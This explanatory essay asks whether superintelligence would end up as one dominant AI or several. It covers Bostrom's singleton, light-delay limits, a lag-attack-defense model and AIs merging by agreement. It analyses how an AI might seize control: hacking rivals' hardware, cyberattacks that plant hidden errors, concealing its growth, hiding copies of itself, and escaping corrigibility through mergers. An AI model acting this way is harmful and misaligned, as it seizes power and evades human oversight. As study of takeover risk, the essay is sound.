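# One superintelligence or many: singleton and multipolar outcomes, and whether light-speed delay could keep AI systems diverse

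## What are a singleton, a multipolar world and latency?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who expect such systems disagree about how many would hold significant power. One possibility is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an outcome in which a single agent controls the world. Another is a multipolar world, in which several agents, or a great many, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

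No signal travels faster than light, so a mind spread over a large distance has to wait for signals from its distant parts. The faster it thinks, the more thinking it could do during the wait. Distance alone might therefore keep AI systems separate, and so diverse.

### Bostrom's concept of a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) takes the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". At a minimum, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The strongest state is not a singleton if a coalition of other states could bring it down.

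Very different arrangements would count as singletons. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, and an "upload" (a human mind copied into a computer) that has been enhanced until it dominates the world. He also allows for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold the same values, those values and their holders would together form an "agency" in his broad sense.

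A moral code that enforces itself could do the same. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check who complies, the rest have a selfish reason to join, so the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal custom of shaking hands would not qualify.

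All these forms can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom had already tied the concept of a singleton to global efficiency in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), a mailing-list post he wrote while still looking for a good definition. The economist Robin Hanson had described a Darwinian race to colonise space that consumes resources everyone could have used. Bostrom held that no world with a singleton would contain such a race, because it is globally wasteful. He left open what goal the efficiency would serve. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, sets a looser requirement, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

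A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democratic state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom imagines one that uses evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, if diversity helped it reach its goals. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site, adds that the diverse forms of organisation must stay within strict limits. A world full of different AI systems could therefore still be a singleton, so evidence that distance keeps minds different is not by itself evidence that it keeps them independent.

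Bostrom notes that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart for any causal contact, and that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations existed within reach. His definition does not settle the wide range of cases in between. For example, Earth and the nearest star are in causal contact because signals can travel between them, but each signal takes more than four years to arrive. An authority on Earth would count as a singleton over both only if it could still prevent threats and exert control using information that old.

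### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

He argues from history that humans have moved to higher levels of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to multinational organisations, regional alliances and international governance. If the trend continues, it points to a single level at the top. The trend is real, but it supports this conclusion less firmly than the list suggests, because there were many city-states and nation states, each with rivals of its own kind. The record is therefore evidence that units grow larger, but not of what happens when only a few remain. The newer alliances and international bodies coordinate states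 but cannot overrule the strongest of them.

Bostrom's other reasons concern technology and consent. Better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication and AI could all make a singleton easier to form, though he notes that cryptography might hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could give one agency a lead that it then uses to stop others from catching up. A lead large enough to let its holder take complete control is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. A singleton could also form because people want one. Support might grow if global coordination problems became more pressing, and a catastrophe could speed this up, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom adds that people may resist a singleton if they see that its disadvantages would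 outweigh its benefits.

He adds that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, because the same surveillance and security technologies could suppress every internal challenge. If so, the world would need to unify only once to stay unified, which makes it easier to believe that a singleton will "eventually" form. The hypothesis is also harder to test, since no period of division, however long, would refute it. The reasoning fails if the chance of unification shrinks quickly enough over time, which spreading out across space might cause.

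### A few powers or a vast population

*Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. It names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that such outcomes are more likely. *The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, defines a unipolar outcome as one in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, and a multipolar outcome as one in which several do so by cooperating or fighting.

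A world can be classified differently depending on whether we count its minds or its top authorities. Five superintelligences under a treaty that none of them could break would be multipolar by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's count but a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A democratic world republic with no superintelligence would also be a singleton, but it would fall outside Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's question. "Multipolar" contrasts most clearly with "singleton" when it refers to power, meaning that several agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

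That description still covers two very different worlds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on what might follow human-level AI, distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. The essay treats the difference as a sliding scale, and the number of agents affects how one can analyse the outcome. Game theory describes the choices of four powers, since each can watch, bargain with and threaten the other three. Nobody can keep track of a trillion agents, so the useful tools there come from economics and evolutionary biology, which study prices and selection. In both cases an analyst has to know how the agents interact as well as what each of them wants.

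Property is a better guide than numbers alone for telling a diluted world from a singleton with many inhabitants. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that under a singleton, anyone who owns anything does so at the singleton's whim, because it could rearrange all holdings tomorrow. Forecasts in which people and AIs keep trading and holding capital therefore tend to assume a multipolar world, often implicitly.

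### One mind, one set of goals, one authority

In his 1998 post, Bostrom wrote that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind"; it might have one mind or contain many. Three kinds of unity are easy to confuse here.

Parts form *one mind* when each needs the others' latest results before it can continue thinking, as with the two hemispheres of a human brain, which are joined by a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Parts have *one set of goals* when they want the same things. The branches of a retail chain all try to sell the same goods at a profit, but the Lisbon branch can make decisions without waiting for the Osaka branch. Parts live under *one authority* when a single decision-maker has the final word over them. The citizens of a federal republic, for example, can disagree widely and still obey its highest court.

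A retail chain has shared goals and a common authority, its head office. Two copies of one AI program on different planets, with no way to communicate, would have shared goals but no common authority. Bostrom's singleton by convergence of values resembles this second case, so it fits poorly with his own definition, which requires a singleton to be able to prevent internal threats. If one group's values later drifted from the rest, nothing in the arrangement would guarantee that anyone could bring that group back.

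The three depend on communication in different ways. The parts of a single mind must exchange messages at every step of their thinking, so any delay slows the thinking down. A single authority needs reports and orders to arrive in time for it to intervene. It may have years to settle a boundary dispute but only minutes to stop an attack. Parts that share a set of goals need no messages once each has its copy, as long as the copies stay the same. Delay therefore limits a single mind far more directly than a single authority or set of goals, so even if no single mind could span the solar system, a single government might.

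### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries per second. O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth* divides the latency of a network into four delays: propagation (the signal travelling along the link), transmission (the sender pushing all the bits onto the link), processing and queuing. Better equipment can reduce the last three almost at will. Putting a 10-megabit file onto a link takes ten seconds at one megabit per second and a tenth of a second at a hundred. Propagation has a floor, which follows from the distance *d* and the speed of light in a vacuum, *c*, or 299,792,458 metres per second:

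minimum latency = *d* / *c*

The limit applies to matter and energy as well as information. Quantum entanglement does not get around it, because entanglement alone cannot transmit a message.

Bandwidth has no comparable limit in practice, because operators can lay more fibres or send more wavelengths of light down each one. Park, in notes for a networking course at Purdue University, compares adding bandwidth to widening a highway. More data gets through, but each bit travels no faster.

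Engineers can still reduce the latency of today's networks. Glass slows light to about two-thirds of *c*. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu, 2021) simulated sending signals by laser between satellites, through vacuum, and found that latency between Toronto and Sydney was about 18 milliseconds, or 24%, lower than over fibre. Cables also take indirect routes. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Abdu Jyothi and colleagues, 2018) reports that round trips on the internet took three to four times as long as light would need along the shortest surface route. The paper's proposed network, which adds chains of microwave towers to fibre, came within about 5% of the minimum in simulations for the United States and Europe. Engineers could therefore cut latency on Earth by a factor of three or four, after which only shorter distances would reduce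 it further.

The table gives one-way delays. The sizes of the chip and the building are round figures. The distance to the Moon is the average given by Wibisono, in *How far away is the Moon from the Earth?*, and the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, comes from NASA's *Our Nearest Celestial Neighbor?*

| Path | Distance | Delay in vacuum | Delay in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
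| Across a chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | – |
| Across a large building | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 1.5 microseconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | – |
| Earth to the Sun | 150 million km | 8.3 minutes | – |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.25 light-years | 4.25 years | – |

Sending a question and receiving the answer takes twice as long, or 2.6 seconds for the Moon and eight and a half years for Proxima Centauri. The delay grows by a factor of about a billion billion from the top row to the bottom.

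The delay across a single building already affects how companies build AI hardware. A processor running at three billion cycles per second completes 3,000 cycles in the time light takes to cross 300 metres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data centres, calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in connecting AI chips tightly with one another and with storage. Fairwater has two storeys because stacking the machines fits more computing power into a smaller footprint and so reduces latency, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains.

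Discussions of very large AI systems sometimes consider only bandwidth. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that an AI the size of a big corporation could communicate internally with almost no overhead, because computers can exchange terabytes per second while people exchange about one word per second. This argument is strong for sharing knowledge or goals, since a wide enough channel can carry a complete copy of a mind, but weaker for parts that have to think in sync. A signal from New York to Sydney takes at least 53 milliseconds to arrive, however wide the channel, and a reply takes at least as long again.

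## How could one AI gain control of everything?

While all the leading AI systems are on Earth, light delay does little to protect them from one another, because a signal reaches the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. Whether one system could take control then depends on how far ahead it is and what it can do before its rivals catch up.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to take complete control. An agent could have this advantage and never use it, in which case no singleton would form.

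The argument that an AI could get this far usually starts with an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. It reaches a "crossover point" after nine months, when its own work begins to drive most of its improvement, and the rest takes only three months. If one project starts six months before the next, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

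An AI would still have to turn its intelligence into power. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes trade and conflict as two ways to acquire outside resources. An AI could sell its services and buy hardware with the proceeds, or it could break into other people's computers and run on them. The stolen machines would speed up its research, and the results would help it break into better-defended machines. Conquest often gains people little, since much of what a person can produce depends on skills that nobody can seize. But an AI could copy itself onto captured hardware and use it as well as the previous owner did. Hoffman notes that potential victims could respond by rigging their systems to become useless when captured.

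### What a lead is worth

Suppose a project's capability doubles every *T*. After a time *t* it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). A rival on the same path that started later by *L* has grown by only 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

ratio = 2^(*L*/*T*)

For a lead of three months, the result depends enormously on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
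|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| One month | 3 | 8 times |
| One week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

The formula no longer contains the time *t*, so the leader's relative advantage never grows if the doubling time is constant. A modest advantage becomes a huge one only if the doubling time shrinks, as it does after the crossover point in Bostrom's example.

The formula does not give the ratio needed for control. The United States has an economy hundreds of times larger than North Korea's and still could not disarm North Korea without grave risk. "Capability" also has no natural unit, so the doubling has to refer to something countable, such as research output.

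The lead might not stay at three months. Hoffman gives several reasons why the front-runners might stay close together. Secrets leak, and it is easier to reproduce something known to work than to discover it. A leader might also earn most by renting out its AI, which rivals could then use for their own research. But a leading project could at some point stop maximising its income and put all its AI's effort into self-improvement. Hoffman thinks that could open a decisive gap if most progress stays inside the project that makes it.

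### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only time, not capability. Their paper is a draft posted for comments, and no published version appears to have replaced it. They imagine two power-seeking AIs, the first of which tries to disable the second. An "attack" is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence. Each AI first goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence.

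The model has four durations: takeoff time (TT), attack time (AT), defence time (DT) and lag time (LT), which is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff. The leader can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The second AI can have its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. One power results if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out because both AIs need the same amount, which delays the attack and the defence equally. A one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff therefore give the same outcome if the other three durations stay the same. Those durations would probably differ in practice, since an AI that develops within a week is likely to plan attacks quickly too.

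This result conflicts with Bostrom's view that the shape of the takeoff matters. The conflict arises because the model makes the simplifying assumption that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one, however strong either side is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the speed of takeoff would matter again if the odds of success depended on relative strength. It would affect those odds through the ratio 2^(*L*/*T*).

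The condition favours the leader. A defender that works at the same speed as the attacker still loses because it started later, and if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, no defence is fast enough.

To get probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the three remaining durations as normally distributed. The table gives their two cases, with standard deviations in brackets. The defender's delay is LT + DT − AT, so a positive number means the attack comes first. The durations can be in days or any other unit, as long as they all use the same one.

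| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Defender's delay | Probability of one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | about 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | about 0.003 |

These probabilities are extreme partly because the assumed uncertainties are small. If the standard deviations of lag and attack time in the second case were 15 instead of 3, the probability of one power would rise from 0.003 to about 0.29. Nobody can estimate to within 10% how long a superintelligent attack would take, so the larger standard deviations better reflect what anyone knows.

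Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks will take less time than either defences or the lag. They argue this partly from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. The balance may reverse when both sides invest heavily, because the defender can eventually run out of flaws to fix. Their illustrative probabilities put the chance of a single power at 0.92 or higher for someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks to take days.

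### Would the leader attack?

The simple model makes the leader attack automatically. In a later version, it attacks only if it expects to do better that way. Write *W* for the value it places on attacking and winning, *F* for attacking and failing, and *N* for not attacking. If *p* is its probability of success, attacking is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which exceeds *N* when

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

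If the leader values winning at 100, holding back at 50 and failing at 0, attacking makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If failing would leave it no worse off than holding back, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than either alternative, so they think leaders would usually attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

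The leading AI may not know that it is ahead. If it is certain that six months separate it from a rival but only 50% sure which of them is ahead, it has a lower chance of winning and more reason to defend itself. Extra rivals have a similar effect, because it can win only if AT < LT + DT holds against every one of them.

Another assumption is that the two AIs cannot strike a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight. On his account, each side may have reason to misrepresent its strength, and neither may be able to promise credibly that it will not attack later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between AIs and humans. If AIs could make binding promises to each other, the case for attacking would be much weaker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept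 that large gains from trade might also give the leading AI a reason to keep a deal.

Other assumptions may cause the model to underestimate the chance of a single power. In the model, one completed defence protects its owner permanently, and the AIs meet only once. A real leader whose first attack failed could try again.

### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

A leader might not need to attack anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) asks whether the country ahead in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output through growth alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

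If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times its size. After AGI, growth might instead speed up as an economy gets bigger, because output could buy more AI and robots, which are themselves labour and would produce more output. Suppose that each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and that two economies of size 60 and 40 neither trade with nor copy each other. By the time the larger one becomes infinite in this model, the smaller one has only tripled, to 120. Physical limits would stop the larger economy's growth long before that, but it could already be far ahead by then.

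Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest. If the United States produced 25%, the countries producing the other 75% could band together and outgrow it. Davidson thinks an AI leader could reach the required share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers or keep them on favourable terms. If breaking off trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left.

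Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI might make this worse for the leader, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. For example, American AI systems might earn the most by instructing German workers in German factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

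A country or company could also dominate others without military action by claiming resources in space, according to *How to make the future better*. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its economy, no country's share would change. But a country that already had 90% of world output could make a temporary lead permanent, because it would keep the territory even if its rivals later copied its technology.

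Even a country that produced 99% of the world's output would be a singleton only if it could act as one agent and prevent other states from threatening it. But it might contain many companies and AI systems with different goals, and some of the states producing the remaining 1% might have nuclear weapons.

Davidson says that outgrowing the world would also eventually require output to double every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that output could double in weeks at the limit of technology. A Forethought podcast episode (2026) revisits the case for weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources would impose.

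### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Several AI companies now measure how much their own systems contribute to research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

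A success rate that doubles in seven months does not mean that capability doubles every seven months, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have started handing over different work as the agents improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same article reports that agent work per researcher grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days every day. That figure measures effort, and staff still credited people with most of the core ideas behind the company's latest models.

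Speeding up some tasks can speed up the whole project only slightly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, research would be at most five times as fast.

The most direct estimate of overall speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks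 into one scale, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls and interviews, where users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier review by METR (2026) found such surveys to be weak evidence, partly because of small samples and the way the questions were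 framed.

None of these measurements gives a value for *T*, because a point on the index is not defined as a fixed multiple of anything. But they suggest how *T* may be changing. If equal gains on the index represent equal multiples of capability, then doubling the speed of progress halves the doubling time. In the formula 2^(*L*/*T*), halving *T* has the same effect as doubling *L*, so a three-month lead would now give the same advantage as a six-month lead did before. With a three-month lead, a fall in *T* from a year to six months would raise the advantage from 1.2 times to 1.4 times. Reducing *T* from a year to a week would take a 52-fold acceleration.

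Analysts disagree about whether the acceleration will feed on itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would halt progress within 12 months, but was not confident about this. Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Below that strength, AI still speeds up research, but each round of improvement contributes less to the next.

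## Would several rival AIs remain several?

An AI that cannot take control quickly has to live alongside its rivals. The world might then stay divided, because the weaker AIs can unite against the strongest. It might also unify without a fight, if the AIs decide they would do better as one.

### Why the first AI might not win

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, published in January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the conditions for a singleton will probably not hold, though he is far from certain. The leading AI would have to double its capability many times before the next one caught up, and Millidge doubts that self-improvement will be fast enough.

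Part of the doubt concerns diminishing returns. An AI company has to roughly double its training resources for each further equal reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms have improved by a fairly steady percentage each year, but the field has grown quickly meanwhile, so steady progress seems to need more and more effort. Millidge also gives the counterexample of computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades, apparently without the same growth in the number of people working on them.

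Diminishing returns would help followers catch up. Suppose an AI's capability grows at a rate proportional to its own square root, so that an AI twice as capable improves only 1.4 times as fast. Capability then grows with the square of time. A leader that starts three months before its rival is four times as capable when the rival has run for three months, 1.6 times as capable when the rival has run for a year, and 1.1 times as capable when it has run for five years.

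Each round of improvement also takes time. Millidge estimates that training a successor model takes three to six months, and new chips and power supplies can take years. A leader a few months ahead might finish only one or two rounds before its rivals reach its current level. These delays would matter less if an AI could learn as it worked, or rewrite the software around its neural network without retraining the network. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI can shorten the rounds, but halving them would still leave them far longer than the hours or seconds that some early forecasts assumed.

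The leader would then have to turn its advantage into control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way, since an AI inside a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or plant errors that nobody notices. Political influence builds over election cycles that last years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably also take longer than a few months.

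### Coalitions against the leader

A leading AI that fails to win quickly could still grow a little faster than its rivals until it dominates. Millidge argues that the rivals would anticipate this. He compares it to multiplayer strategy games, in which the other players usually ally against the strongest one, and the players often end up in two blocs of almost equal strength.

Suppose three AIs hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the world's military and industrial strength, and the stronger side always wins. The leader can beat either rival alone, but it loses to both together, by 40 to 60. If it attacks one, the other has a strong reason to help the victim, because a leader that absorbed the victim would hold 70% against the survivor's 30%.

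The weaker pair have a combined strength of 60 against the leader's 40, so they win as long as mistrust and poor planning waste less than a third of their strength.

The coalition also has to act before the leader matches its combined strength, which happens once the leader has grown by half, from 40 to 60. If the leader doubles in strength every year while the others don't grow, they have about seven months to notice, agree on a plan and carry it out, or 18 days if it doubles every month.

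Secrecy could use up all that time. Rivals that believed the leader was still at 40 would see no reason to attack until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI would be good at keeping such secrets because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

The leader could also try to win over one of its rivals. If the two defeated the third AI and divided everything in proportion to their strength, the partner's share would rise from 30% to 43%, but it would then face an AI with 57% and have no ally left. By joining the other weak AI instead, and splitting the leader's share equally, it could end up with 50%. A far-sighted AI should therefore refuse the leader's offer unless it has good reason to trust the leader afterwards. If AIs could make unbreakable promises, the leader could break up the coalition more easily.

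Games make balancing look easier than it is. Millidge notes that players can talk to one another instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas states have often had poor communications and other priorities. Each weaker AI might also hope another would do the fighting. Still, he thinks that if no AI wins early, the most likely result is a small group of AIs in a fairly stable balance.

The balance among rival AIs could still fail later, for instance if one kept the others from settling space. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly warns that a second technological transition could be large enough to give one of several superintelligences a decisive strategic advantage.

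### Merging by agreement

A balance of power uses up resources through arms races even when nobody fights. Bostrom adds that a singleton created in advance could be fairer than one that a winner imposed. An AI with a 40% chance of winning a war for everything has a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. A treaty that guaranteed it 40% would give it the same share it would get on average by fighting, without the risk or the losses of war.

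The difficulty is making sure everyone keeps to the treaty. The signatories could inspect one another's data centres and software, or build a separate AI to enforce the terms. If that AI could overrule all the signatories, it would be a singleton.

Rival AIs might go further and replace themselves with a single AI. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing-list post, the computer engineer Wei Dai considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to manage more employees whose interests differ from its own. Two AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and handing over all their information and property to it.

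It may be very hard to prove what software an existing AI is running. Dai proposes that two AIs instead build a successor together, so that both can examine every part as it goes in. Once they are satisfied, they never need to check again. They could choose a site that both can monitor and transfer their resources in stages, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one point. If this works for two AIs, it could work for more, and Dai suggests that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

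If *U*_A and *U*_B measure how well an outcome satisfies each AI's goals, the successor would try to maximise

*U* = *w* *U*_A + (1 − *w*) *U*_B

where *w* is the weight that the two agree to give A's goals. A weighted average is not always a compromise, however. Suppose each unit of energy can produce three points for A or two points for B. With equal weights, the successor spends all the energy on A, because three is more than two. Adjusting the weights does not help. If *w* is above 0.4, A gets everything, and if it is below 0.4, B does. Averaging works better if A and B need different resources, or if each cares less about extra energy the more it already has. Otherwise they would need another rule, such as a fixed share of the energy for each.

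AIs that could not build a joint successor might instead rewrite themselves to share one set of goals, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so. Dai points out that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. The result would look much like Millidge's two rival blocs.

Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), which treats merging as one example of how AIs might coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can. The post responds to Robin Hanson's hope that AIs will keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace, so humans could not rely on those laws to protect them too.

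The post also identifies an obstacle to merging. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change them. A corrigible AI could not easily merge with one that was not, because their successor could not both accept and reject human control. Developers who kept control of their AIs might therefore prevent mergers, but Dai warns that those AIs could lose out to others that were free to merge.

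Current AIs cannot merge in this way, because their goals are spread through neural networks and nobody knows how to extract them as a formula that another AI could check or average. An AI could also hide a copy of itself on a distant computer before handing over its property, which a human party to a treaty cannot do. Even with perfect enforcement, the two would have to agree on *w*, and each would have reason to exaggerate its strength. But AIs that could merge would gain an advantage over those that could not, so competition might favour designs whose goals are easy to inspect.

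### Copies and the size of firms

Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that one AI could also come to run much of the economy by copying itself, without merging with any other AI. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, and they benefit from networks that become more useful as more people join. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging.

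Suppose one company is the only maker of a chip and another is the only maker of the robot that uses it. Production costs nothing, and the number of robots sold is 100 minus the price. If the companies are separate, each adds its own markup. The chip-maker does best by charging 50, the robot-maker then charges 75, and they sell 25 robots for a combined profit of 1,875. A merged company would supply its own chips at cost, charge 50 for a robot and sell 50 of them, for a profit of 2,500. Customers would pay less and the owners would earn a third more.

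Human firms stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Few of those pairs need to deal with each other, but a large firm still needs layers of managers, many of whom spend their time checking that others do their jobs. Employees may hide mistakes, compete for promotion or build their own departments at the company's expense.

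Dai expects most of these costs to disappear if every worker is a copy of one AI with the same goals. A manager could ask a copy how long a job would take and get an honest answer. The copies would not need goals of their own in any strong sense, as long as they were all trying to do what the same person wanted. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that an economy would be most efficient if copies of a single AI controlled everything. Dai thinks some countries might see this and put their whole economies under one AI, which would let them outcompete countries that did not.

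Copies of an AI that share every goal can still know different things and be good at different tasks, and it takes effort to keep them all informed. In the discussion of Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that the main difficulty in the large companies where he had worked was understanding an enormous, complicated plan, rather than having different goals from the company. A firm that owns a whole industry also has no competitors to compare itself with, so it may not notice that one of its divisions is badly run.

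Dai replied that the firm could let each division run almost like a separate company, with its own accounts, and intervene only when coordinating them would clearly help. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests are the larger problem. But Dai remained unsure, partly because Hanson had said that people who share all their values can still coordinate badly.

Law and politics could also limit the size of AI firms. Shah expects competition law to keep restraining companies, and worries more about governments that their citizens no longer control. He also doubts that a country would disappear merely because its economy was less efficient. Dai answers that such a country would still lose influence as others grew, and recalls that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be doing well. Dai admits that the Soviet example is also a warning against using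 theory to predict how economies will develop.

Under this argument, each leading AI has a reason to expand, but it doesn't follow that one must absorb the rest. Two rival AIs could both run enormous firms of loyal copies and grow at the same rate.

### How close is the race in late 2026?

Millidge's case depends on a close race, and public tests show one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. An earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

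Two points is a small gap. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leaders by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI equated to a lag of four months, or six on a stricter test. At that rate, a two-point gap would be a lag of about four to six weeks. The gap is also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since Epoch AI's range for a single model often spans about ten points.

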